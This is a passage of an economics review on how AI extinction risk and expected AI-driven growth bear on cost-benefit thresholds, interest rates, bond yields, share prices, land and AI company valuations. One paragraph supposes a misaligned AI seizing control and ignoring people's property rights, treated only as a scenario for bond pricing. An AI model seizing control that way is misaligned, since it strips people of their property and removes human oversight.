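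Nobody can use past cases to estimate the risk of transformative AI the way insurers do for house fires, and Growiec and Prettner admit that there isn't even a close historical analogy. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and Leigh acknowledges in a lecture for the Australian Treasury that it makes expected values harder to use. A skeptic could go further and say that the models only turn a guess about q into a guess about policy, since somebody who assumes 1 percent will find that AI is worth the risk and somebody who assumes 50 percent will find that it isn't.

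A common approach is to calculate the cut-off for q, the probability of misalignment. A planner can do this without knowing q, because the cut-off depends only on the welfare of the two futures in which people survive. Growiec and Prettner choose this approach because they don't trust any estimate of q. It is also easier to agree on whether q is above the cut-off than on its exact value. If the cut-off is 13 percent, people who believe q is 30 percent and people who believe it is 90 percent can agree to refuse the AI.

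The reply is correct, but it helps only if all plausible values of q fall on the same side of the cut-off, and the estimates above fall on both sides. The cut-off also depends on uncertain inputs. Lashkari points to studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income, which imply a γ between 0.3 and 0.8, well below the values preferred by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner. In the tenfold example, that would raise the cut-off from 13 percent to between 33 and 49 percent.

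Lashkari also suggests that planners who can't put a probability on each possible q could judge every option by the worst value of q they consider possible. If q might be anywhere from 1 to 25 percent, they would treat it as 25 percent and refuse the AI. This rule avoids the need for an average, but planners still have to choose the upper end of the range. With no evidence to limit that choice, they would reject almost any new technology that somebody could imagine ending the world.

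Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, considers whether concern about extinction resembles "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your money by promising an enormous reward, however unlikely the promise is to be true. It doesn't in Jones's spending model, at least when only people alive today count. The value of their lives is large but finite, so the best amount to spend falls to zero once the risk is small enough. The objection is stronger when a planner also counts a vast number of future people, because even a tiny probability of extinction can then dominate the calculation.

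Leigh responds to the problem of missing data by arguing that, without cost–benefit analysis, governments would lack a disciplined way to think about the size of the loss. They would still have to decide whether to permit or slow down AI, and each decision would imply something about q.

We can at least use a cut-off to infer what else a person must believe to accept a given risk. The heads of several AI companies have put the risk at 10 to 25 percent and continue to build. With γ = 2, Jones's model justifies a risk that high only if AI also makes people live much longer. If these executives don't expect that, they must value extra wealth far more than most estimates of γ suggest, or think that a rival would build something at least as dangerous if they stopped. Growiec and Prettner, like Jones, suspect that many of the people making these decisions are unusually willing to take risks. If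 so, we can infer little from the risk they accept about what everybody else would choose.

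## What extinction risk does to interest rates

People's beliefs about transformative AI can affect how much they save. Someone who thinks humanity will die out before 2045 has no reason to save for 2046, and someone who expects everyone to be very rich by then has little reason to. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract money, so both beliefs should raise real interest rates.

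### A saver's choice between now and later

Suppose a saver can buy an inflation-linked bond that turns one unit of consumption today into e^r units in a year, where r is the real interest rate. Buying it means consuming one unit less now. The cost is u′(c₀), the marginal utility of consumption today, meaning the extra welfare from one more unit. Next year, each unit that the bond pays adds u′(c₁) to the saver's welfare. The saver multiplies this by e^(−ρ) because it comes later, and by e^(−δ) because humanity may not survive the year. The cost and the benefit are equal when

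u′(c₀) = e^(r − ρ − δ) × u′(c₁).

At a higher interest rate the saver should buy more bonds, and at a lower one fewer.

With the utility function from the welfare calculations, marginal utility is c^(−γ). If consumption grows at rate g, marginal utility next year is e^(−γg) times today's, so the equation holds only if

r = ρ + δ + γg.

Economists call this formula without the extinction hazard δ the Ramsey rule. If time preference ρ is 1 percent, γ is 2 and growth is 1.5 percent, the rule gives a real interest rate of 4 percent. A hazard of 1 percent a year raises it to 5 percent. The constant ū, which sets the value of being alive and had a large effect on the cut-offs, does not appear in the formula because buying the bond does not change it.

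In a January 2023 online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an extreme example. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. If you borrow $10 at zero interest, you will repay $5 on average, because there is a 50 percent chance that nobody will be alive to collect the debt. Borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100 percent, when you would owe $20 if you survived.

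Expecting much higher consumption can affect interest rates even more. If you were certain to consume ten times as much next year, and γ were 2, an extra dollar next year would be worth only one cent to you today. You would be willing to borrow at any rate below 9,900 percent.

A whole society, however, can't borrow from its own future. If everybody tries to spend more today and production stays the same, the interest rate rises until people are content to consume what is available. In a real economy, people could also consume more by investing less, so consumption would start higher and grow more slowly. With γ = 2, a 1 percent hazard might therefore raise the interest rate by one percentage point, or leave the rate unchanged and lower consumption growth by half a point, or some of each. The usual calculations hold the path of consumption fixed and so give the largest effect on interest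 rates.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, a draft paper based on the post, use logarithmic utility and a ρ of 1 percent. Growth of 1 percent implies a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies a rate of 31 percent, which they describe as unprecedented. (In their notation, δ is the probability of survival, the opposite of its meaning in the formula above.) According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), a 2026 version of the paper keeps the main conclusion that either rapid growth or an existential threat from AI would raise long-term real rates.

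The size of the growth effect is very uncertain. Economists usually set the intertemporal elasticity of substitution between 0.2 and 2, which means a γ between 5 and 0.5. With a ρ of 1 percent, 30 percent growth could imply an interest rate anywhere from 16 to 151 percent. The extinction hazard adds the same amount to the interest rate whatever γ is, because a payment that nobody is alive to receive is worthless to any saver.

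Chow and colleagues also look at models in which people can't insure against losing their incomes, in which each generation saves only for its own old age, or in which aversion to risk is separate from willingness to move consumption between dates. Extinction risk raises the interest rate in all of them.

All of this applies to long-term rates. Prices and wages adjust slowly, so over a year or two a central bank can raise or lower real rates, and high rates then cause slow growth instead of reflecting fast growth.

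### Uncertainty about growth

When people don't know how fast the economy will grow, they have to average marginal utility over the possible futures, and the poor ones count for more. Suppose γ is 2 and consumption next year will be either 50 percent higher or 50 percent lower than today, with equal probability. An extra unit would be worth 0.44 in the good case and 4 in the bad one, compared with 1 today. The average is 2.2, even though expected consumption hasn't changed. People respond by saving more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate. If growth follows a bell curve with average g and variance Var(g), the formula becomes

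r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²Var(g).

Apart from δ, this is Weitzman's expression for the value of a safe unit of future consumption, rewritten as an interest rate.

The last term is small in ordinary times. The standard deviation of yearly consumption growth in the United States was about 1.7 percentage points between 1954 and 2004, which lowers the interest rate by less than a tenth of a point if γ is 2. But AI makes people unsure what the long-run growth rate will be, and an error in a growth rate compounds over time. In a model in the appendix to Andrews and Farboodi's paper, the effect of this uncertainty on a bond's yield is proportional to the bond's maturity. The yield on a 20-year bond falls by 0.4 points if the standard deviation of the long-run growth rate is one percentage point, and by 3.6 points if it is three.

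Uncertainty can therefore cancel the whole effect of faster growth on interest rates. Suppose investors used to be sure of 1.5 percent growth. They now see an 80 percent chance that AI will bring 5 percent growth and a 20 percent chance of a long decline in which consumption shrinks by 2 percent a year. Expected growth has more than doubled, to 3.6 percent, but the yield on a 20-year bond is still about 4 percent.

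Uncertainty about the extinction hazard matters much less. If δ is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, it adds 0.9 percentage points to the 20-year yield, compared with one point for a known hazard of 1 percent. The hazard can't lower the yield, because it can't be less than zero.

### A 20-year bond under different beliefs

The next table gives the price of a bond that pays one unit of consumption in 20 years, with ρ = 1 percent and γ = 2. Under ordinary growth, consumption rises by 1.5 percent a year. In the abundance branch, people have so much that an extra unit of consumption is worth nothing to them. The probabilities are illustrative, and ordinary growth has the remaining probability.

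| What investors believe | Price today | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth is certain | 0.449 | 4.0% |
| 20% chance of extinction before the bond matures | 0.359 | 5.1% |
| 20% chance of 10% growth a year, starting now | 0.362 | 5.1% |
| 20% chance of extinction and 20% chance of abundance | 0.270 | 6.6% |

A 20 percent chance of extinction cuts the bond's price by a fifth and adds about 1.1 percentage points to its yield. Adding a 20 percent chance of abundance brings the total rise in yield to about 2.6 points.

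Growth of 10 percent a year has almost the same effect on the payment's price as extinction. After 20 years, people would consume more than seven times as much as today, and an extra unit of consumption would be worth only a 55th of what it is worth now. The payment would still be worth something to them, but too little to add much to its price.

A bondholder who survives the 20 years in the second row will have earned 5.1 percent a year, which may seem too high in hindsight. The extra return compensates for the chance that extinction would have made the payment useless. It resembles the extra interest that lenders demand from a borrower who may go bankrupt, except that the risk exists even if the borrower's finances are sound.

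Yields on bonds of different maturities could, in principle, show when investors expect the danger. If the 20 percent risk is spread evenly over the 20 years, yields on all bonds of up to 20 years rise by 1.1 percentage points. If all of the risk falls in year 15, the 10-year yield is unaffected, while the 20-year yield rises by 1.1 points and the 30-year yield by 0.7.

In their online post, Chow and colleagues calculate the interest rate for a more detailed set of beliefs. They take the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives from forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It starts at 2 percent and rises to 4 percent, for a cumulative chance of roughly 63 percent by 2052. They assume that the AI has a 15 percent chance of ending humanity, and that otherwise growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. With logarithmic utility and a ρ of 1 percent, the 30-year real rate is 5.9 percent,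 compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI is impossible.

Raising the probability of misalignment from zero to 100 percent increases the 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. The probability that transformative AI arrives has a much bigger effect. A 10 percent chance of arrival by 2043 adds 0.5 percentage points, a 20 percent chance adds 1.1, and a 45 percent chance, which is close to Cotra's forecast, adds about three.

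This is the reverse of the planner's problem, where whether to allow an attempt at transformative AI depends on q and not on the probability of arrival, p. Even if we could work out exactly what bond investors believed about the arrival of AI, we would know almost nothing about whether they thought it was worth building.

### Why doom and post-scarcity have the same price

Andrews and Farboodi prove a more general version of this result in their appendix. Their model has an uncertain date T, which could be the date of an extinction or the start of a post-scarcity society in which everybody can have whatever they want. Until T, people get utility from consumption in the usual way. After T, their welfare is U*, which can be arbitrarily high or low but doesn't depend on how many bonds or other assets they own.

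U* affects people's total expected welfare, but it can't affect what they will pay for a bond, because buying one more bond doesn't change it. The stochastic discount factor for a payment h years from now is therefore

M = e^(−ρh) × u′(C_h) / u′(C₀) if the payment comes before T,

and M = 0 if it comes after T, where C is total consumption. The bond's price is the average value of M, so its yield is

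yield = ρ − (1/h) log P − (1/h) log E[u′(C_h) / u′(C₀)],

where P is the probability that T has not arrived by year h, and E is the average over the futures in which it hasn't. The second term is the extra yield that investors demand because the bond may stop mattering, and it corresponds to δ in the simpler formula. The third covers growth and uncertainty.

Extinction and post-scarcity both affect the bond's price only through P. The price would stay the same if investors who expected a 20 percent chance of extinction came to expect a 20 percent chance of post-scarcity instead. It would also stay the same if they decided that extinction was a thousand times worse than they had thought.

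Financial theory normally assumes that M is always above zero. Otherwise, an investor could get for free a claim that might pay something, and everybody would want as many of these claims as possible. But M can be zero in futures where humanity is extinct, because nobody would be alive to use the payment. An investor would pay nothing today for a bond that pays a million dollars only if nobody is alive on the payment date. An ordinary bond combines a worthless claim like this one with a claim that pays only if people are alive. Extinction risk lowers the bond's price by shifting probability toward the futures in which its payment is worthless.

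Andrews and Farboodi use this to test for other explanations of a price change. Suppose a government bond costs 0.45, and a company's promise to pay on the same date costs 0.36 because the company may go bankrupt. A new 20 percent chance of extinction lowers both prices by a fifth, to 0.36 and 0.288, so the government bond still costs 1.25 times as much. If the ratio changes, something other than the probability of a zero discount factor must have changed. But the test can't distinguish extinction from post-scarcity, since neither changes the ratio.

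The assumption that assets stop mattering is much easier to accept for extinction than for abundance. If the owners of AI companies keep control of most resources after a growth explosion, or if people still compete for beachfront houses, then wealth held at T could matter a great deal afterward. People who expected this would save more in advance, so the expectation of abundance would lower interest rates.

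Severity can also affect prices indirectly, through what people do about the risk. In the baseline of Jones's model of safety spending, society gives up 15.8 percent of GDP each year for a decade. People consume less during that decade and more afterward, so consumption grows faster over the 20 years from the start of the spending. With γ = 2, this would add about 1.7 percentage points to the 20-year yield, on top of the direct effect of the hazard. A society that considered extinction a small loss would not make this sacrifice. Similarly, Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who think markets underestimate AI could borrow at today's low rates to fund safety research now.

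Prices are independent of how bad extinction is only if people take the risk as given. This assumption is a reasonable approximation for bond investors today, because the world spends a tiny share of its income on AI safety.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Rare disasters, which leave survivors, lower the yield on a safe bond instead of raising it. Economists turned to them because the interest-rate formula had long predicted higher real rates than those observed. With γ = 4, a ρ of 3 percent and growth of 2.5 percent, the formula gives 12.7 percent. In the G7 countries, short-term government debt earned an average of 1.7 percent a year after inflation between 1954 and 2004.

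In 1988, the economist Thomas Rietz suggested that investors were allowing for rare disasters such as the Great Depression. Many economists doubted that such disasters were frequent or severe enough to explain asset prices, so Barro counted them in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006). He found 60 episodes in 35 countries over 100 years in which output per person fell by at least 15 percent, mostly because of the world wars and depressions. A country thus had a 1.7 percent chance each year of entering a disaster, and output per person fell by an average of 29 percent in these episodes.

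Adding these disasters to the model lowers the expected real return on government debt from 12.7 to 3.5 percent, because people accept a low return on an asset that still pays out when they are poor. Each percentage point of yearly disaster risk lowers the return by 5.3 points, whereas the same probability of extinction would raise it by one point.

The 20-year bond in the table above shows the same contrast. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that at least some people survive. The survivors consume less in year 20 than they would have with ordinary growth, and the bond still pays in full.

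| What happens with a probability of 20% | Yield on the 20-year bond |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 4.0% |
| Survivors have a third less to consume | 2.9% |
| Survivors have half as much to consume | 1.7% |
| Survivors have a tenth as much to consume | −11.2% |
| Nobody survives | 5.1% |

The yield falls as the disaster gets worse, then jumps once there are no survivors. A return of −11.2 percent is unrealistic, since people would store canned food long before they accepted it. But the direction is right, because a survivor living on a tenth of normal consumption would value an extra unit a hundred times as much as someone with normal consumption would.

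A small chance that a catastrophe would leave survivors can therefore keep bond yields unchanged even when investors consider extinction a serious risk. Suppose investors think there is a 20 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within 20 years. If one catastrophe in four would leave survivors with half their usual consumption, the two effects cancel and the yield stays at 4 percent. If survivors would have only a tenth of their usual consumption, one catastrophe in a hundred is enough for the effects to cancel.

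The effects cancel only if the bond pays the survivors in full, and there is some historical reason to doubt that it would. Barro finds that government debt earned an average of 7.5 percent a year after inflation during the Great Depression. But in the countries with usable records, it lost 9 percent a year during the First World War and 18 percent during the Second, mostly because of inflation. Barro allows for this by assuming that governments partly default in 40 percent of disasters.

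An AI catastrophe might be worse for bondholders than a war. If a misaligned AI took control and left people alive but ignored their property rights, bonds would pay nothing, so fear of this outcome would raise yields, as fear of extinction does. But if the AI only took over people's jobs and bonds kept paying, fear of that outcome would lower yields. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models the second kind of disaster, in which AI displaces investors' consumption and they look for assets that will protect them.

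### When faster growth might not raise rates

Some economists doubt that rapid growth would raise interest rates, even if the growth were certain. Most of their arguments concern the growth term, γg, and do not affect the extinction term, δ.

Short-sighted savers are an exception because they would ignore both prospects. Chow and colleagues point out that interest rates would not react if everybody were short-sighted, but would react if households were short-sighted and professional investors were not.

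Unequal gains affect only the scenario in which the economy grows, since extinction would affect everybody. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Maresca in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent.

People may also care about how their consumption compares with other people's. Chow and colleagues consider the extreme case in which utility depends only on the difference between a person's consumption and the average. If AI makes everyone ten times richer, that difference stays at zero for a typical person, and an extra unit of consumption is as valuable as before. Expected growth then gives people no reason to save less, so the growth term disappears. Fear of extinction would still raise the interest rate, because consuming more than others has no value to people after they die.

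Envy completely removes growth's effect on the interest rate only if it takes a very particular form. Suppose people care about their own consumption minus nine tenths of the average. When all incomes double, this difference doubles too, so growth still raises the interest rate by the full γg. If people instead care about the ratio of their consumption to the average, the coefficient on growth becomes 1, whatever γ is, and 30 percent growth would still add 30 percentage points to the interest rate.

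New products may be a better reason to doubt that growth affects interest rates. Someone who became extremely rich in 1900 could buy more horses and servants, but not antibiotics or air travel. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however much they already consume. Chow and colleagues take this argument from work by Philip Trammell and accept that it could remove the effect.

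Decker, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI could lower rates. Decker reasons that if goods in general became much better at the same prices, a dollar would buy more satisfaction in the future than it does today, so people would save more, which would push rates down. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better.

That conclusion doesn't follow from better quality alone, which makes an extra dollar more valuable only if γ is below 1. Suppose γ = 2 and every good becomes twice as enjoyable at the same price. This is equivalent to having twice as much of everything, so each unit of enjoyment is worth a quarter as much as before. An extra dollar buys twice as many units, so it is worth half what it used to be, and people have less reason to save.

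Decker's argument works better for products that no amount of today's goods can replace. If people expected to be able to buy an expensive treatment by 2045 that added 50 years of healthy life, many would start saving for it now, even if they expected to be much richer by then. Those who thought humanity would be extinct by 2045 would not save for it.

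## What extinction risk does to share prices, land and AI companies

A bond pays a fixed amount, while a company's dividends can grow with the economy until extinction ends them. Faster growth makes future dividends larger, but it also makes each unit of them worth less, because people will be richer.

### A share in the whole economy

Imagine a single share that pays out everything the economy consumes. Consumption is 1 today and grows at rate g, so the dividend in year t is e^(gt). Given time preference ρ and extinction hazard δ, one unit of consumption promised for year t is worth e^(−(ρ + δ + γg)t) today. Multiplying the two gives today's value of that year's dividend, and adding up all the years gives

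price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + δ + (γ − 1)g).

If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 2 and growth is 2 percent, the share costs 33 times its yearly dividend. An extinction hazard of 1 percent a year lowers that multiple to 25. With no hazard but growth of 10 percent, the multiple is 9. The table repeats the calculation for other values of γ.

| γ | 2% growth | 2% growth, 1% hazard | 10% growth | 10% growth, 1% hazard |
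|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 111 | 53 | 200 | 67 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 33 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 17 | 5 | 5 |

Shares can be cheap in a booming economy because people value each unit of a dividend less when they consume more. A dividend due in 20 years is five times as large with 10 percent growth as with 2 percent growth. But if γ is 2, people who consume five times as much value each unit only a 25th as highly, so the whole dividend is worth a fifth of what it would be with 2 percent growth. If γ is 0.5, each unit keeps 45 percent of its value, and the larger dividend is worth more than twice as much. At γ = 1 the two effects cancel.

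Growth therefore lowers the ratio when γ is above 1, which in this model means an intertemporal elasticity of substitution, 1/γ, below 1. The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues reverses this condition but correctly gives the example that, with an elasticity of 0.1, news of faster growth would make shares fall sharply. Chow and colleagues add that macroeconomists usually assume an elasticity below 1 and finance researchers one above 1. Economists therefore disagree even about whether an AI boom would raise or lower the average share price.

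The fall is also temporary. With γ = 2, news of 10 percent growth would immediately cut the share's price by 73 percent. The price would then rise by 10 percent a year instead of 2, and in about 16 years it would reach the level it would have had under ordinary growth.

When γ is above 1, expectations of faster growth from AI and fears of extinction both lower the ratio. When γ is below 1, faster expected growth raises the ratio while extinction risk lowers it, so a share price could stay the same even if investors' expectations had changed a lot. For example, at γ = 0.95, the ratio stays at 111 if growth rises from 2 to 10 percent and there is a yearly extinction risk of 0.4 percent.

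### Why extinction can't explain the extra return on shares

Shares have historically earned more than safe bonds. One proposed explanation is that shares lose more than bonds in rare disasters, so investors want a higher return for holding them. Extinction risk can't explain the gap this way because, as Chow and colleagues point out, extinction makes the return on both −100 percent.

Suppose investors would require a return of 2 percent on bonds and 7 percent on shares if there were no risk of human extinction. If that risk were 1 percent a year, they would pay less for both, and as long as humanity survived they would earn about 3 percent on bonds and 8 percent on shares, so the gap would still be five percentage points.

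Unequal gains from AI could increase the extra return on shares. In Maresca's model, it grows from 6 percent to over 20 percent, according to Marginal Revolution.

A change in the extinction hazard most affects the prices of assets that pay far in the future. If investors who had ignored extinction came to believe in a permanent hazard of 1 percent a year, a one-year bond would lose 1 percent of its value and a 30-year bond would lose 26 percent, about as much as the share in the whole economy.

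### Which companies would collect the profits

Nobody can buy a claim on the whole economy, and a company's share of total income may change a lot. If γ is 2 and growth rises from 2 to 10 percent, the economy will be 2.2 times as large in ten years as it would otherwise have been. But a company's dividend in that year has to be five times as large to be worth the same today. So the company must more than double its share of total income for that dividend to keep its value. For the dividend due in 20 years, its share must grow fivefold. Most companies can't do this, because one company's share can grow only if others' shares shrink.

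Chow and colleagues doubt that investors can count on AI developers to be the exception. When they wrote, OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' profits, and other developers had been urged to sign a "windfall clause" committing them to give away profits above some limit. A government might also seize, or try to seize, a company that had built transformative AI.

The risk that the government will seize a company without compensation lowers its share price in the same way as extinction risk. If the chance of seizure is 1 percent each year, the ratio in the first example again falls from 33 to 25. But government bonds would still pay after a seizure, so their yields need not change, whereas extinction risk would raise them.

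In 2023, stock market investors also couldn't buy shares in some of the most important AI developers. If everybody expected a private company to build transformative AI, the share prices of public technology companies might not reflect it. This problem has since shrunk. According to Associated Press' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026), SpaceX went public in June 2026, four months after merging with the AI developer xAI. Anthropic followed in November with a record offering of $81.3 billion, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, was still private and planned to list in 2027. The company that eventually earns most of the profits may also not exist yet.

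### Land and commodities

If AI can replace workers but not land or minerals, the owners of land and minerals might collect much of the gain from growth. Chow and colleagues say the prices of land and commodities could "skyrocket" in that case, but warn that this depends on how well AI can substitute for them, which nobody knows. Higher interest rates would also reduce the present value of future rents.

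The interest-rate effect can be very large. With ρ = 1 percent and γ = 2, a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the interest rate from 5 to 21 percent. If rents grow as fast as the economy, the price of land falls from 33 to 9 times its yearly rent, just as the share price falls relative to earnings. For land to stay at 33 times rent, rents would have to grow by 18 percent a year, eight percentage points faster than the economy. Landowners who started with 5 percent of all income would then receive all of it in about 37 years.

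A sudden jump in rents is easier to imagine. If land's share of income rose at once from 5 to 50 percent, its price would rise 2.7-fold, even at the higher interest rate. Land could therefore be a good investment in an AI boom, but its price would rise much less than its rent.

Extinction would make land, like everything else, worthless to people. The expectation of extinction could also lower commodity prices beforehand, because the owner of an oil field would have less reason to save oil for later.

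### AI shares as insurance against AI

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to investors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would word the risk that their clients might end civilization. This risk is an unusual one to disclose because investors can't escape it by buying another company's shares.

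Extinction risk could reduce the share price of an AI company more than that of a brewery. Suppose the AI company gets 90 percent of its value from futures in which transformative AI arrives, and the brewery gets 20 percent. If investors learn that transformative AI has a 20 percent chance of ending humanity, the AI company loses 18 percent of its value and the brewery loses 4 percent.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, suggests that people may buy AI shares as insurance against losing out to AI, as well as for their profits. Someone whose salary would disappear in an AI boom might want shares that would soar at the same time, and might accept a high price for them.

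In the model, a typical household invests in public shares, while a separate group of AI owners holds private stakes that the household can't buy. Ordinary growth is 2 percent a year. Each year there is a small probability of a singularity, which raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less than before.

AI companies pay 15 percent of all dividends at first and 32 percent after a singularity. Total dividends also grow by half, so those of AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by a fifth. With Chen's γ of 4, the household, now poorer, values each extra unit of consumption about 3.2 times as much as before. A singularity therefore multiplies the value of a year's dividends to the household by about 10 for AI shares and by 3.8 for other shares.

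The next table gives the resulting price-dividend ratios. Without any chance of a singularity, both kinds of share would have a ratio of 9.5. The last row follows from the same formula, though Chen doesn't report it.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
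| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| 1% | 100% | 8.6 | 8.6 |

With a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity that causes displacement, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. If the same singularity is certain to cause extinction, the difference disappears and both kinds of shares become cheaper than they would be with no singularity. This is because AI shares insure investors against displacement, and insurance is worthless to investors who don't survive to collect it. The more investors fear extinction rather than unemployment, the smaller the premium they will pay for AI shares.

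The high price also depends on incomplete markets, meaning that people can't insure against every risk they face. Here the household can't buy founders' stakes, shares in private companies or shares in companies that don't exist yet. If it could buy enough of these to share fully in the gains, its consumption would rise by 50 percent in a singularity, and it would no longer need the protection. With a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, the ratio would then be about 9.1 for AI shares and 8.8 for other shares.

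By this logic, new stock market listings should slightly reduce the premium. They have done little to complete the market so far, since Anthropic sold only about 5% of its shares to the public in its offering.

Government transfers could replace the missing insurance. Chen considers a larger singularity that makes the economy ten times richer but halves the household's consumption. In this case, demand for insurance is so strong that AI shares have no finite price. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if more than a quarter of the money went to waste. People who expected such a tax would pay less for AI shares because they would have less need for the insurance.

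There is little evidence yet that investors think this way. The NASDAQ index, which holds many technology companies, has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the model. But Chen acknowledges that faster earnings growth accounts for part of the difference, and that the S&P 500 is also full of AI companies. Ordinary optimism about profits would produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to show that investors knowingly accept a lower average return on AI shares in exchange for protection.

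AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen supplied a one-and-a-half-page outline and 25 tests, and agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly revised and checked the text. Chen then chose the best of five drafts, corrected a few errors by hand and wrote the preface. Readers don't have to trust the agents for the share prices in the table, because anyone can recompute them from the model's equations.

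The paper also argues that households might block an AI that would make society richer, because they can't insure against losing out. Chen warns in the preface that this proposition is wrong as written and holds only if extinction risk is left out, which the agents had failed to notice. The utility function in that part of the paper omits the constant ū, so extinction would count as an improvement. This mistake would invalidate a calculation of whether AI is worth the risk, but it doesn't affect the share prices.

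### What technology companies' spending implies

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from what companies spend rather than from share prices. A company that buys hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment presumably expects the equipment to earn back its cost.

They added up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly from the companies' own filings and forecasts.

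| Year | Capital spending | Compared with all US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 3.3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 19.2% |

The forecast for 2026 is equal to 2.4 percent of US GDP. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent in the late 1990s.

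In Wachter and Wachter's model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to how productive that equipment is. They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that the $155 billion the five companies spent in 2022 only replaced what had worn out. The companies would then have owned $620 billion of equipment. They are expected to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. More than half of that would replace worn-out equipment, and the rest would expand the stock to 2.7 times its original size. The spending will therefore lose money unless AI equipment has become about 2.7 times as productive.

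This method can be used without knowing what return the companies require. A higher required return reduces how much equipment they want both before and after the boom, so it cancels out of the ratio.

The figure of 2.7 applies to the AI sector, which was only about 3 percent of the economy before the boom. Wachter and Wachter allow for another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, each with a probability of 50 percent. In an interview published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter said that a coin flip is the best way to model the fact that "nobody knows".

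| Further booms | Probability | GDP added by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of a further AI boom after 2030. In May 2026, companies in the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times their dividends, a dividend yield of roughly 1 percent. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a return of about 8 percent a year, which is the 2.7 percent yield on 30-year inflation-linked bonds plus about 5 percent for risk. To get that return, investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A further AI boom would need a 4 percent chance of arriving each year to produce that expected growth.

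By 2050, AI adds 30 percent to GDP on average if there are no booms in 2029 or 2030, and 231 percent if there are two. With two booms, the middle 80 percent of simulations range from 58 to 440 percent.

With a risk aversion of 3 and an elasticity of substitution of 1, Wachter and Wachter conclude that the safe interest rate would rise by only about half a percentage point and the extra return on shares by about three points. These increases are for the long run, when AI makes up nearly all of output. When AI is 8 percent of output, the interest rate rises by about 0.2 points and the extra return on shares hardly changes. Yields on government bonds might rise even less, because growth makes public debt easier to repay. This could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the increase for US bonds.

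The 2.7 figure relies on assumed spending for 2027, which accounts for 44 percent of the total, because none of the five companies had published a formal forecast for that year. If they spend only as much in 2027 as in 2026, the figure falls to 2.4. It would be about 2.3 if equipment lasts six years instead of four. For individual companies, the method gives values from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. These are still very large increases in productivity, so the broad conclusion about what the companies are betting on holds.

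The bet could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter discuss the possibility of a bubble, like the overbuilding of fiber-optic cable in the 1990s, and of a race in which each company invests as if it will win most of the market, though they can't all do so. But managers may instead be too cautious, and the estimates of GDP leave out any benefit to the rest of the economy. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that in the model, AI companies "grab the profits and we all just pay them money". The model also leaves out bailouts. Companies that expected the government to rescue them might invest this much even if they expected a smaller boom.

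The 4 percent chance of later booms is much less secure. If investors require a risk premium of 3 percent instead of 5, the chance drops below 3 percent. The dividend yield also leaves out the money companies return through share buybacks, which make dividends per share grow faster than total dividends. Wachter and Wachter then apply a growth rate implied by the entire S&P 500 to the AI sector alone.

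Their model includes ordinary disasters, which reduce consumption by 15 percent, but no extinction. Adding a constant extinction hazard would leave the boom needed to justify companies' spending at 2.7, because the hazard would act like a higher required return and cancel out. If the hazard appeared only when the AI boom began, the boom needed would rise slightly, to 2.8 for a new hazard of 1 percent a year and 3.3 for 5 percent. The increase is small because AI equipment wears out so quickly that it has to pay for itself within a few years, so a catastrophe in the 2040s has almost no effect on whether to buy it.

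The inference from share prices would also hold, but only for futures in which humanity survives. The bond yield in the calculation already includes any compensation for extinction risk, so the 7 percent is the growth that investors expect if humanity survives. With a 1 percent extinction hazard, average growth over all futures would be about 6 percent.

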